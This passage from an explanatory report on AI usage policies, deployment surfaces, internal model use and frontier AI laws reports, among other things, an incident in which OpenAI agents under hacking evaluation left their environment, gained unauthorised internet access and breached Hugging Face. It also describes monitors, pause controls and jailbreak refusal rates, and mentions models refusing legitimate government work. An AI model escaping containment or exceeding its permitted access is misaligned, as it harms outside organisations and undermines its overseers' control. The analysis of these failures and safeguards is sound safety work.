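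Understaffing may be part of the explanation. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to check every route before launch, or to fix them all at once afterwards.

### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI protects teenagers through both the model and ChatGPT. It trained the model, Astra, to apply stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. The model should also avoid romantic roleplay with these users. Outside the model, OpenAI hides some sensitive content from teenagers, encourages breaks during long ChatGPT sessions and offers parental controls.

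The limits trained into the model could carry over to a developer's product if the developer gave the model the user's age. The developer would also have to build its own parental controls and break reminders. If the developer of a homework helper does none of this, its users don't get these protections, even though OpenAI has kept its promises about ChatGPT.

OpenAI could apply its limits for teenagers to every API product unless the developer showed that its users were adults. This would protect children using apps whose developers had never thought about age. It would also create work for thousands of businesses with no young users, and a clinic that treats adults with eating disorders might get unhelpfully cautious answers until it showed that its patients were adults. A narrower rule could cover only products likely to attract teenagers, such as games and study aids, but OpenAI would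 then have to identify those products.

xAI's protections for teenagers differed between Grok's mobile app and website. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok with teenage accounts from November 2025 to January 2026. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the app asked for an age at sign-up and limited users who reported being under 18 to the default chat, two children's voice modes and one companion character. The website did not check ages at all, so teenagers could avoid these limits by using it instead. They could also lie about their age in the app.

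Even when users gave their real age, the limits sometimes failed. In long conversations, the companion meant for teenagers started replying in the voices of adult characters and gave access to sexual content. Common Sense Media also found that @Grok had weaker rules than the app on stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories. After 14 January, @Grok had the strictest announced rules on images, so a parent could not have picked one surface as the safest for everything.

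### Who can use Astra's strongest cyber functions

OpenAI restricted Astra's cybersecurity functions mainly by type of user. At launch in September 2026, only a small group of testers could use all of them. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, and that OpenAI described the testers as responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to extend advanced access next through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for defenders.

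Everyone else got a version that could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but blocked tasks such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's monitoring also considers more context for the higher-risk accounts that get stricter refusals.

A security team may need to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw in a hospital's software is serious, and a criminal could use the same exploit to attack the hospital. Their requests may look identical, so knowing who is asking can help where a text filter cannot.

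The general limit also applies across surfaces. Fortune (2026) reported that the version for ordinary customers, including those who use the API or Amazon's cloud service, would refuse "advanced cybersecurity tasks". If ChatGPT refuses to help an attacker, they therefore shouldn't be able to get the same help by opening an API account. By contrast, when @Grok refused people, they could go to Grok's website instead.

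These limits still depend on safeguards that can fail. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's classifiers and monitoring would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. Outsiders also can't judge how well OpenAI chose its testers, because it declined to name them.

Much of the burden of access limits falls on legitimate defenders. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. It also warned that its safeguards could interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

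When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. A false alarm could therefore ruin an API job that has been running for hours. The difference is justified because software often calls the API with nobody watching, so OpenAI can't assume that someone is there to review the action. If a developer had a reliable way to ask a responsible person to review it, there would be a good case for letting the task continue after the review.

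### When different rules for different users make sense

xAI also separated users on 9 January, when it limited @Grok's images to paying subscribers. The argument for this was that a company can more easily identify someone with a payment card on file. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people could give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that the rule would help to find offenders only after they had made the images. AI Forensics found that verified users had already produced 22% of the account's images before the change.

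Requiring a subscription might deter some abuse, but it doesn't establish whether the person in a photograph agreed to the edit. OpenAI has a much better reason to treat users differently, because a defender's job affects how they are likely to use an exploit.

X's local block had a similar weakness. It applied only where such images were illegal, so people elsewhere could still make them without the consent of the person pictured. Common Sense Media also found that users got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide their location. The harm to the person pictured was the same wherever the image was made. Varying a safeguard by country can make more sense when the law requires a company to restrict something harmless.

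## How usage policies pass through APIs, partners and integrations

An AI company relies on contracts to extend its usage policy to people who use products that other companies have built on its model. It requires these customers to accept the policy and expects them to impose similar rules on their own users. If a customer doesn't, the rules don't reach its users.

### One rule, from the AI company to the user

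Suppose a software firm buys access to Claude through a cloud company, builds an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and sells it to a chain of pharmacies. A customer asks the assistant whether to double the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must review the assistant's recommendation before it reaches the customer, and someone must clearly tell the customer that AI helped produce it.

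| Link in the chain | Whom it binds | Who can see a violation | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | By its own wording, everyone who submits inputs; in practice, those who have accepted it | Anthropic, where it can see the traffic | Anthropic, for accounts it controls |
| Developer's contract, if the firm buys from Anthropic | Software firm | Anthropic, from the firm's traffic | Anthropic, for the whole firm |
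| Cloud company's terms, if the firm buys through a cloud | Software firm | Cloud company; Anthropic only if the arrangement allows it | Cloud company, for the whole firm |
| Partner's terms | Pharmacy, through its contract with the firm; customer, through the pharmacy's terms | Pharmacy and software firm | Software firm, for the pharmacy; pharmacy, for the customer |

Anyone monitoring the traffic could detect the question about the dose, but not whether a pharmacist reviewed the answer before the customer read it. That review happens in the pharmacy, so only the pharmacy and perhaps the software firm know whether it took place. Monitoring works much better for a rule against writing malware, because the violation appears in the traffic.

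Cutting off access is also a crude remedy. If one pharmacy skips the review, Anthropic or the cloud company can suspend the software firm, but this would also cut off the pharmacies that follow the rule. Anthropic's policy allows milder steps, such as a warning or a limit on use. The pharmacy can ban individual customers, but the customer here has done nothing wrong.

Until October 2022, developers had to get OpenAI's approval before launching their apps, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their apps and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. A review before launch lets the AI company ask, for example, who will check an app's medical answers, which it can't learn from traffic. But reviewing every app takes a lot of work, and a developer can change an app after approval.

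OpenAI's current policy requires approval for national security, law enforcement or intelligence uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An app that only uses a model to power its own features doesn't need approval, so a pharmacy assistant built on an OpenAI model could launch without it.

### The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their policies in late 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work in the previous year, and that the new text adds examples of how the rules apply to such work. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

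| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force from 20 November 2026 | In force from 12 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| Products | All OpenAI services | Apps, including Claude Code; the API; access through clouds and authorised resellers; other companies' products that use Claude | Google products and services that refer to the policy |
| Agents | No separate section; the rule on high-stakes automation covers actions and transactions | Users answer for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems | No separate rule |
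| High-stakes uses | Human review in areas such as credit, housing, medicine and employment | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI was involved | Human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm people's rights |
| Other duties for developers | Involve a licensed professional if a tool gives tailored advice that requires a licence | Tell the public when they are talking to AI; follow extra guidelines in products for minors | No separate list |
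| Exceptions | For a particular partner, use and set of conditions | Tailored government contracts; adjusted safeguards for some verified users | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or substantial public benefit |

Anthropic's policy names the most deployment surfaces. Its 2024 version applied to anyone who used the company's products and services, and the newer version's list of surfaces makes it harder to argue that a reseller's customer is exempt. Google's policy applies to a product through that product's terms, which must refer to it. For developers, Google's *Abuse monitoring* does this by stating that anyone who uses the Gemini API agrees to the policy.

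The three companies' rules on agents overlap when an agent makes a harmful decision about someone. If an insurer's agent cancelled a customer's coverage with no human involved, the cancellation would probably violate all three usage policies. The rules differ more when an agent does something its developer never intended, such as breaking into another firm's server to finish a task. Anthropic makes the developer responsible for ensuring that the agent's actions comply with its usage policy. OpenAI and Google prohibit using their services for hacking, but a developer could argue that it never used the service for hacking.

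Switching to another company's model can change a developer's duties even if the product stays the same. Anthropic lets an insurer pay a claim without human review, where the law allows, because the decision is wholly favourable to the customer. OpenAI's policy has no such exception and requires human review of automated actions that materially affect a person's interests in insurance, which could include paying a claim.

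Anthropic also changed which businesses have to follow its high-risk rules. Its earlier announcement, *Usage policy update*, limited the rules to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy instead applies them when the model is advising or deciding about a particular person. An employer that used Claude to rank job applicants might once have argued that the rules didn't apply because only its own staff saw the ranking, but ranking candidates is now on Anthropic's list of high-risk uses. Anthropic describes most of its 2026 changes as clarifications, but this one seems to give some business customers new duties.

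Another new rule applies when Claude controls dangerous equipment without a human approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment or a separate controller, not from the model. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. This requirement would matter if Anthropic suspended a factory's account while a robot arm was moving.

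### Clouds and zero data retention

Anthropic's usage policy covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud, so the basic prohibitions are the same as for those who buy directly. Buying through a cloud changes who holds the contract and who sees the traffic. In 2025, Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its service for renting models, that the companies behind the models could not see their prompts or the answers. Amazon ran its own automated abuse detection. Microsoft ran its own filters and abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it sold through its Azure cloud, and let approved customers opt out of human review. Google sells Gemini through its own cloud, so the company that wrote the policy also runs the service.

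These arrangements help protect privacy, since a hospital may not want two companies to handle its patients' records. But the company that wrote the rules may then have to rely on the cloud company to notice violations.

A reseller can also pass on an outdated version of the rules. Databricks, whose data platform offers other firms' models, put a 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* in its documentation. A customer who read only that copy would miss the requirements OpenAI added in November 2026.

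Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the AI company does not store their prompts and answers after responding. Automated filters can still check each message as it passes through, but investigators can't read the conversation later, and it is harder to spot someone who spreads a harmful project over several weeks. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but excluded approved zero-retention customers from those logs. Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Without the flagged conversation, however, the company may find it hard to tell a false alarm from a real violation.

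### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Under its policy, Anthropic may tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. It did this for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement and how it broke down.

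The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partner platforms since March 2025. The platforms agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

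Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two bans. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after deployment. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it.

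In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI would change what surveillance could do.

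Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, his objection was reasonable, because officers can't wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

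On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and announced that the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert sensitive systems. The Pentagon did so in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

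On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk under the law before the court. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

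The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three judges considered the designation reasonable because Anthropic had refused to allow the two uses. They rejected the retaliation claim and, in the majority opinion, raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important military operations.

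According to evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, which answers part of that concern. But a model can still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it, which should reveal many such refusals. The majority's concern therefore applies more to trained refusals than to the contractual bans, which can't stop a model in the middle of an operation.

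The designation that the appeals court upheld is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse's database of court cases. The company argues that the ruling puts American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

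OpenAI's current policy limits some of the same uses. National security customers need OpenAI's approval, must preserve human judgement over the use of force, and must follow its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. Yet in January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. OpenAI's public policy does not explain how a Pentagon contract could satisfy both that instruction and the policy's limits. As Anthropic's case shows, the rules that apply to a government customer may be in a contract that the public can't read.

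### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

A partner can also launch a model without a required approval. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review new models before public release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing search users in India without the board's approval.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times about Microsoft's tests in India. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

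The accounts from OpenAI's side come from people who worked there or sat on its board of directors. Kokotajlo said the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee, who stopped one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned the test in that meeting.

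Microsoft did not treat the test as a launch, perhaps because a small test exposes fewer people to an unreleased model. But those people were still members of the public, and the review was meant to find problems before the public used the model. Microsoft already had a working copy, so it was technically able to run the test without waiting for the board. OpenAI could avoid this problem with most partners by giving them a new model only after the review. That is harder when a partner needs early access to build its product, so the contract with such a partner should at least define a public test as a release.

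### Licences for downloadable weights

Once people can download a model's weights, the licence is the company's remaining means of setting terms for how they use, change and share the model. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, and added a short usage policy. Meta's Llama licences include a longer list of prohibited uses and require anyone who passes a model on to include the licence.

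Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a collection of health models that includes MedGemma, which people can download. It also covers "Model Derivatives", and users must not let others put either the original models or the derivatives to a prohibited use. For example, a hospital might fine-tune one of these models and give a copy to a start-up, which then uses it to promote illegal drugs. The hospital could be in breach if it allowed this, but Google would not know about the transfer or the misuse unless someone reported it.

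A company that does learn of misuse can end the licence, sue, ask a hosting site to remove a modified copy, or ban the offender from its other services. These measures may work against a business with a known address and a reputation to protect, but they do little against an anonymous criminal, who can keep running the model after the licence ends. Google reserves the right to update its health policy, but a new rule doesn't change how a downloaded model behaves.

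Companies therefore have much more control before they release a model's weights than afterwards. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, offer the model only through an API, or test how easily someone could remove its refusals.

A customer can use a model's answers to train another model. OpenAI warns in its policy that this can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. It bans customers from using outputs to train substitutes for its models, and the ban also covers those who only supply the training data. OpenAI can look for signs of this on its API and close the accounts involved. If the customer has already trained a copy and published its weights, the people who download it may have no contract with OpenAI.

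## Models used inside the company

An AI company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. They test it, write code with it and may use it to help build the next one. This internal deployment carries many of the same risks as a public product, but most safety commitments take effect only when the company releases the model.

### Why commitments written for release miss internal use

A launch gives a company a deadline for finishing its tests, publishing a system card and switching on its filters, but no such deadline applies when staff connect a half-trained model to tools. The model may also change every few days as training continues, so there is no finished version for a system card to describe.

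Companies also deliberately reduce safeguards during tests. A filter that blocks requests for a working exploit, for example, would prevent a company from finding out whether the model can write one. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. This is a sound way to measure danger, but it means the model has the fewest restraints at the stage when the company knows the least about it.

The models inside a company may be more capable than anything it sells, and staff can use them more intensively. In the tests behind the July 2026 incident, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. It also gave them 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to act outside their permitted limits as they reasoned for longer.

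### What the frameworks require before release

OpenAI's framework is strictest about models in development at the Critical threshold, where it requires safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans". At the High threshold, OpenAI mainly promises not to deploy a model until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. For cybersecurity, the framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment at this threshold before large-scale internal deployment. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerns that wording. A High model that staff are only testing could fall outside both rules, because testing is arguably not deployment, even if many copies of the model are running.

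Other companies' commitments also differ in whether they cover models before release. The conditions in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy depended on a model's capabilities, so they could apply before release. xAI's limit on dishonest answers prohibits only deployment, so xAI can still train and test a model that exceeds it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models that reach its thresholds for AI research. The Seoul commitments, as written, are broader than any of these because they limit development as well as deployment.

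### What OpenAI monitored before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left their intended environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, also took part.

OpenAI already had a programme for monitoring internal use. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that reviewed coding agents' sessions after they ended. The system used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' actions and reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. After a model built for long tasks took misaligned actions during internal use, OpenAI added a monitor that could pause a session, and only then let staff use the model again.

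According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by the time of the incident the company monitored models' reasoning in many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and in "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not monitor the hacking tests.

OpenAI said it had focused on staff use and frontier training because it considered them the riskiest work, combining capable models with tools, sensitive systems and networks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a simpler reason in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026): the company had underestimated what the model could do.

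These explanations are plausible, but the tests also gave capable models tools, and with fewer safeguards. OpenAI was relying on isolation to contain them.

The tests also lacked the protections that OpenAI's customers get, including standing instructions, classifiers and auto-review, in which a second model checks certain actions before they happen. OpenAI had to turn the classifiers off because they would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure. A monitor that only detects attempts to leave the test would not have interfered with the measurement, so the tests' purpose doesn't explain why OpenAI ran them without one.

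### Warnings and the lawsuit

OpenAI had some warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. In late May, another team had seen agents get internet access they weren't supposed to have, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the wider significance.

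OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the system's ability to recognise this behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the responders let the test continue.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate monitoring and safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. The June alert supports the claim that the company had reason to worry, but it is weaker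 evidence that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, since the people who saw the warnings seem to have misjudged them.

Some laws require reports on internal use, but otherwise outsiders mostly learn about such incidents when a company or its victim discloses them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch suspects that OpenAI felt forced to disclose because Hugging Face had already done so. Linch proposes that companies log all use of untested models and let outside auditors monitor internal deployments.

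### The hundredfold difference

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on the same kind of hacking tasks. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. Elsewhere in its technical report, OpenAI describes a similar drop, to less than 1% of the original rate, with the harness and system prompt of its coding agent Codex. It calls those experiments preliminary and says it compared the results with those from the short, generic instructions it uses to test research models.

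If a model tried to compromise infrastructure in 500 of 10,000 runs with the generic instructions, a hundredfold drop would reduce that to five.

The result is good evidence that the software and instructions around a model can greatly change how it behaves, even on tasks that ask it to hack. It also suggests that OpenAI already had protections that would have made the July tests much safer.

OpenAI's test does not prove that those protections would have prevented the incident. OpenAI wrote it after learning which behaviour to look for, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than a typical one. The company published the size of the drop without the underlying rates, and it changed the harness and the instructions together, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. In July the agents also shared what they had found with one another, so even five successes in 10,000 runs might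 have been enough to cause the incident.

OpenAI could use the production instructions in future hacking tests as long as they don't lower a model's scores, which would make the tests underestimate what an attacker could achieve with the model. Auto-review may suit these tests better because it checks risky actions without telling the model how to approach the task. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI examined.

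The hundredfold figure also doesn't apply to every OpenAI product. A model called through the API with two lines of instructions may be closer to OpenAI's research setup than to ChatGPT.

### Monitoring by capability and tool use

The monitoring rules that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 depend on a model's capability and its use of tools, not on whether it has been released. They cover training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August, they have applied whenever anyone runs Astra with tools connected.

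OpenAI's monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

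OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between types of work. If running the model for a set of tests takes 1,000 hours of chip time, the monitor needs about 200 more. The percentage doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing, so The Next Web's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is misleading. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

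The new rules would have covered the July tests of Sol. They would also have covered the research model if OpenAI had judged it as capable as Sol, but Pachocki says the company got this sort of judgement wrong. The rules could still fail to cover a model at first if it is stronger than its developers expect. Staff can check whether they have connected a model to tools much more reliably than they can judge how capable it is, so a rule based on tool use alone would be harder to misapply, though it would cost more.

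### Changes since August

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November). The table shows how coverage grew.

| Internal work | Before the incident | August 2026 rules | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's coding agents | Most use monitored | Monitoring required for Astra | All use with tools monitored |
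| Reinforcement learning with tools | Many frontier runs monitored | Required for models at Sol's level or above | All monitored |
| Evaluations with tools | Hacking tests behind the incident not monitored | Required for models at Sol's level or above | All monitored |
| Other work with tools | Not all monitored | Required for Astra | All monitored |

OpenAI also now requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The first review therefore covers even models that OpenAI may never sell. Before employees get a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions.

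Training itself may eventually need a similar review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered early guidelines and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

Monitors caught another problem in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Catching this problem is better evidence that the monitoring works than a replay of the July records, because nobody knew in advance what the monitors needed to find. The problem also shows that OpenAI's isolation of its models could still fail two months after the first incident.

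The company has since built a faster way to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research workload in which a model produces output. The system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also halts if the system itself fails. Even with faster controls, stopping the tests sooner in June would have required a different decision.

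When customers use Astra with tools, OpenAI runs a monitor similar to its internal one. But the company found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. If this continues, monitoring will become less reliable for stronger models, which most need to be monitored.

### Anthropic's incident

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July. The Next Web reports that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to Axios, Anthropic said it found the evidence after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring did not flag the access when it happened. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that Meta later made a similar admission.

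At all three companies, the failures happened outside any public launch, but the causes may have differed. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment that its models got out of, while Anthropic attributes its incident to mistakes in how it set up the evaluations. Configuration mistakes may be easier to correct, but they can recur, as OpenAI found in September.

OpenAI paused some of its training in response, while Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Anthropic's decision is easier to defend if it corrected the settings and now monitors its evaluations closely enough to notice the next mistake while a test is still running.

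## Laws that attach duties to the model

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models, whatever products those models end up in. Under all three laws, whether a model is covered depends mainly on compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

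### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. As a guide, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The company that supplies such a model, its provider, must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

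The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below this threshold. Providers of models in this group must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties don't depend on revenue, so a start-up that trains a large enough model has the same duties as Google.

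A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet the rules. A company that doesn't sign it has to show that it complies in another way.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's later amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement of the model rules started on time (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

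### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes operations used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

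The law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, defined as one that with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

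Only large developers face SB 53's civil penalties. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report, but the state could not fine it under the law for failing to do so. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that earned $100 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not count as large until January 2027.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original law used a test based on $100 million in training compute costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test and copied most of California's definitions. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education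 (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

The amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) goes further than SB 53 by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, renew it every two years and help pay for the office. The office can also write further rules, including new reporting requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a similar power to adjust who counted as a developer, but lawmakers removed it. Illinois has since passed a law of the same type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

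| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute test | Over 10^23 operations for general-purpose models; over 10^25 for systemic risk | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Over $500 million for the fuller duties |
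| What counts as release | First supply on the EU market | Making the model available to a third party | As in California, for models with a link to New York |
| Changed versions | Still the same model if the provider makes the change | New report if "substantially modified" | New report if "substantially modified" |
| Downstream developers | Covered after a significant change; one-third of original compute is the guide | Covered if they use over 10^26 operations themselves | Covered if they use over 10^26 operations themselves |
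| Purely internal use | Mostly outside the rules | In the framework, with regular summaries to the state | In the framework, with regular summaries to the state |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

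### When a model reaches the market

Under the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of a business, whether or not it charges. It can do so through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. If a company builds its own model into a chatbot and offers only the chatbot, the model still counts as placed on the market, so the rules for models still apply.

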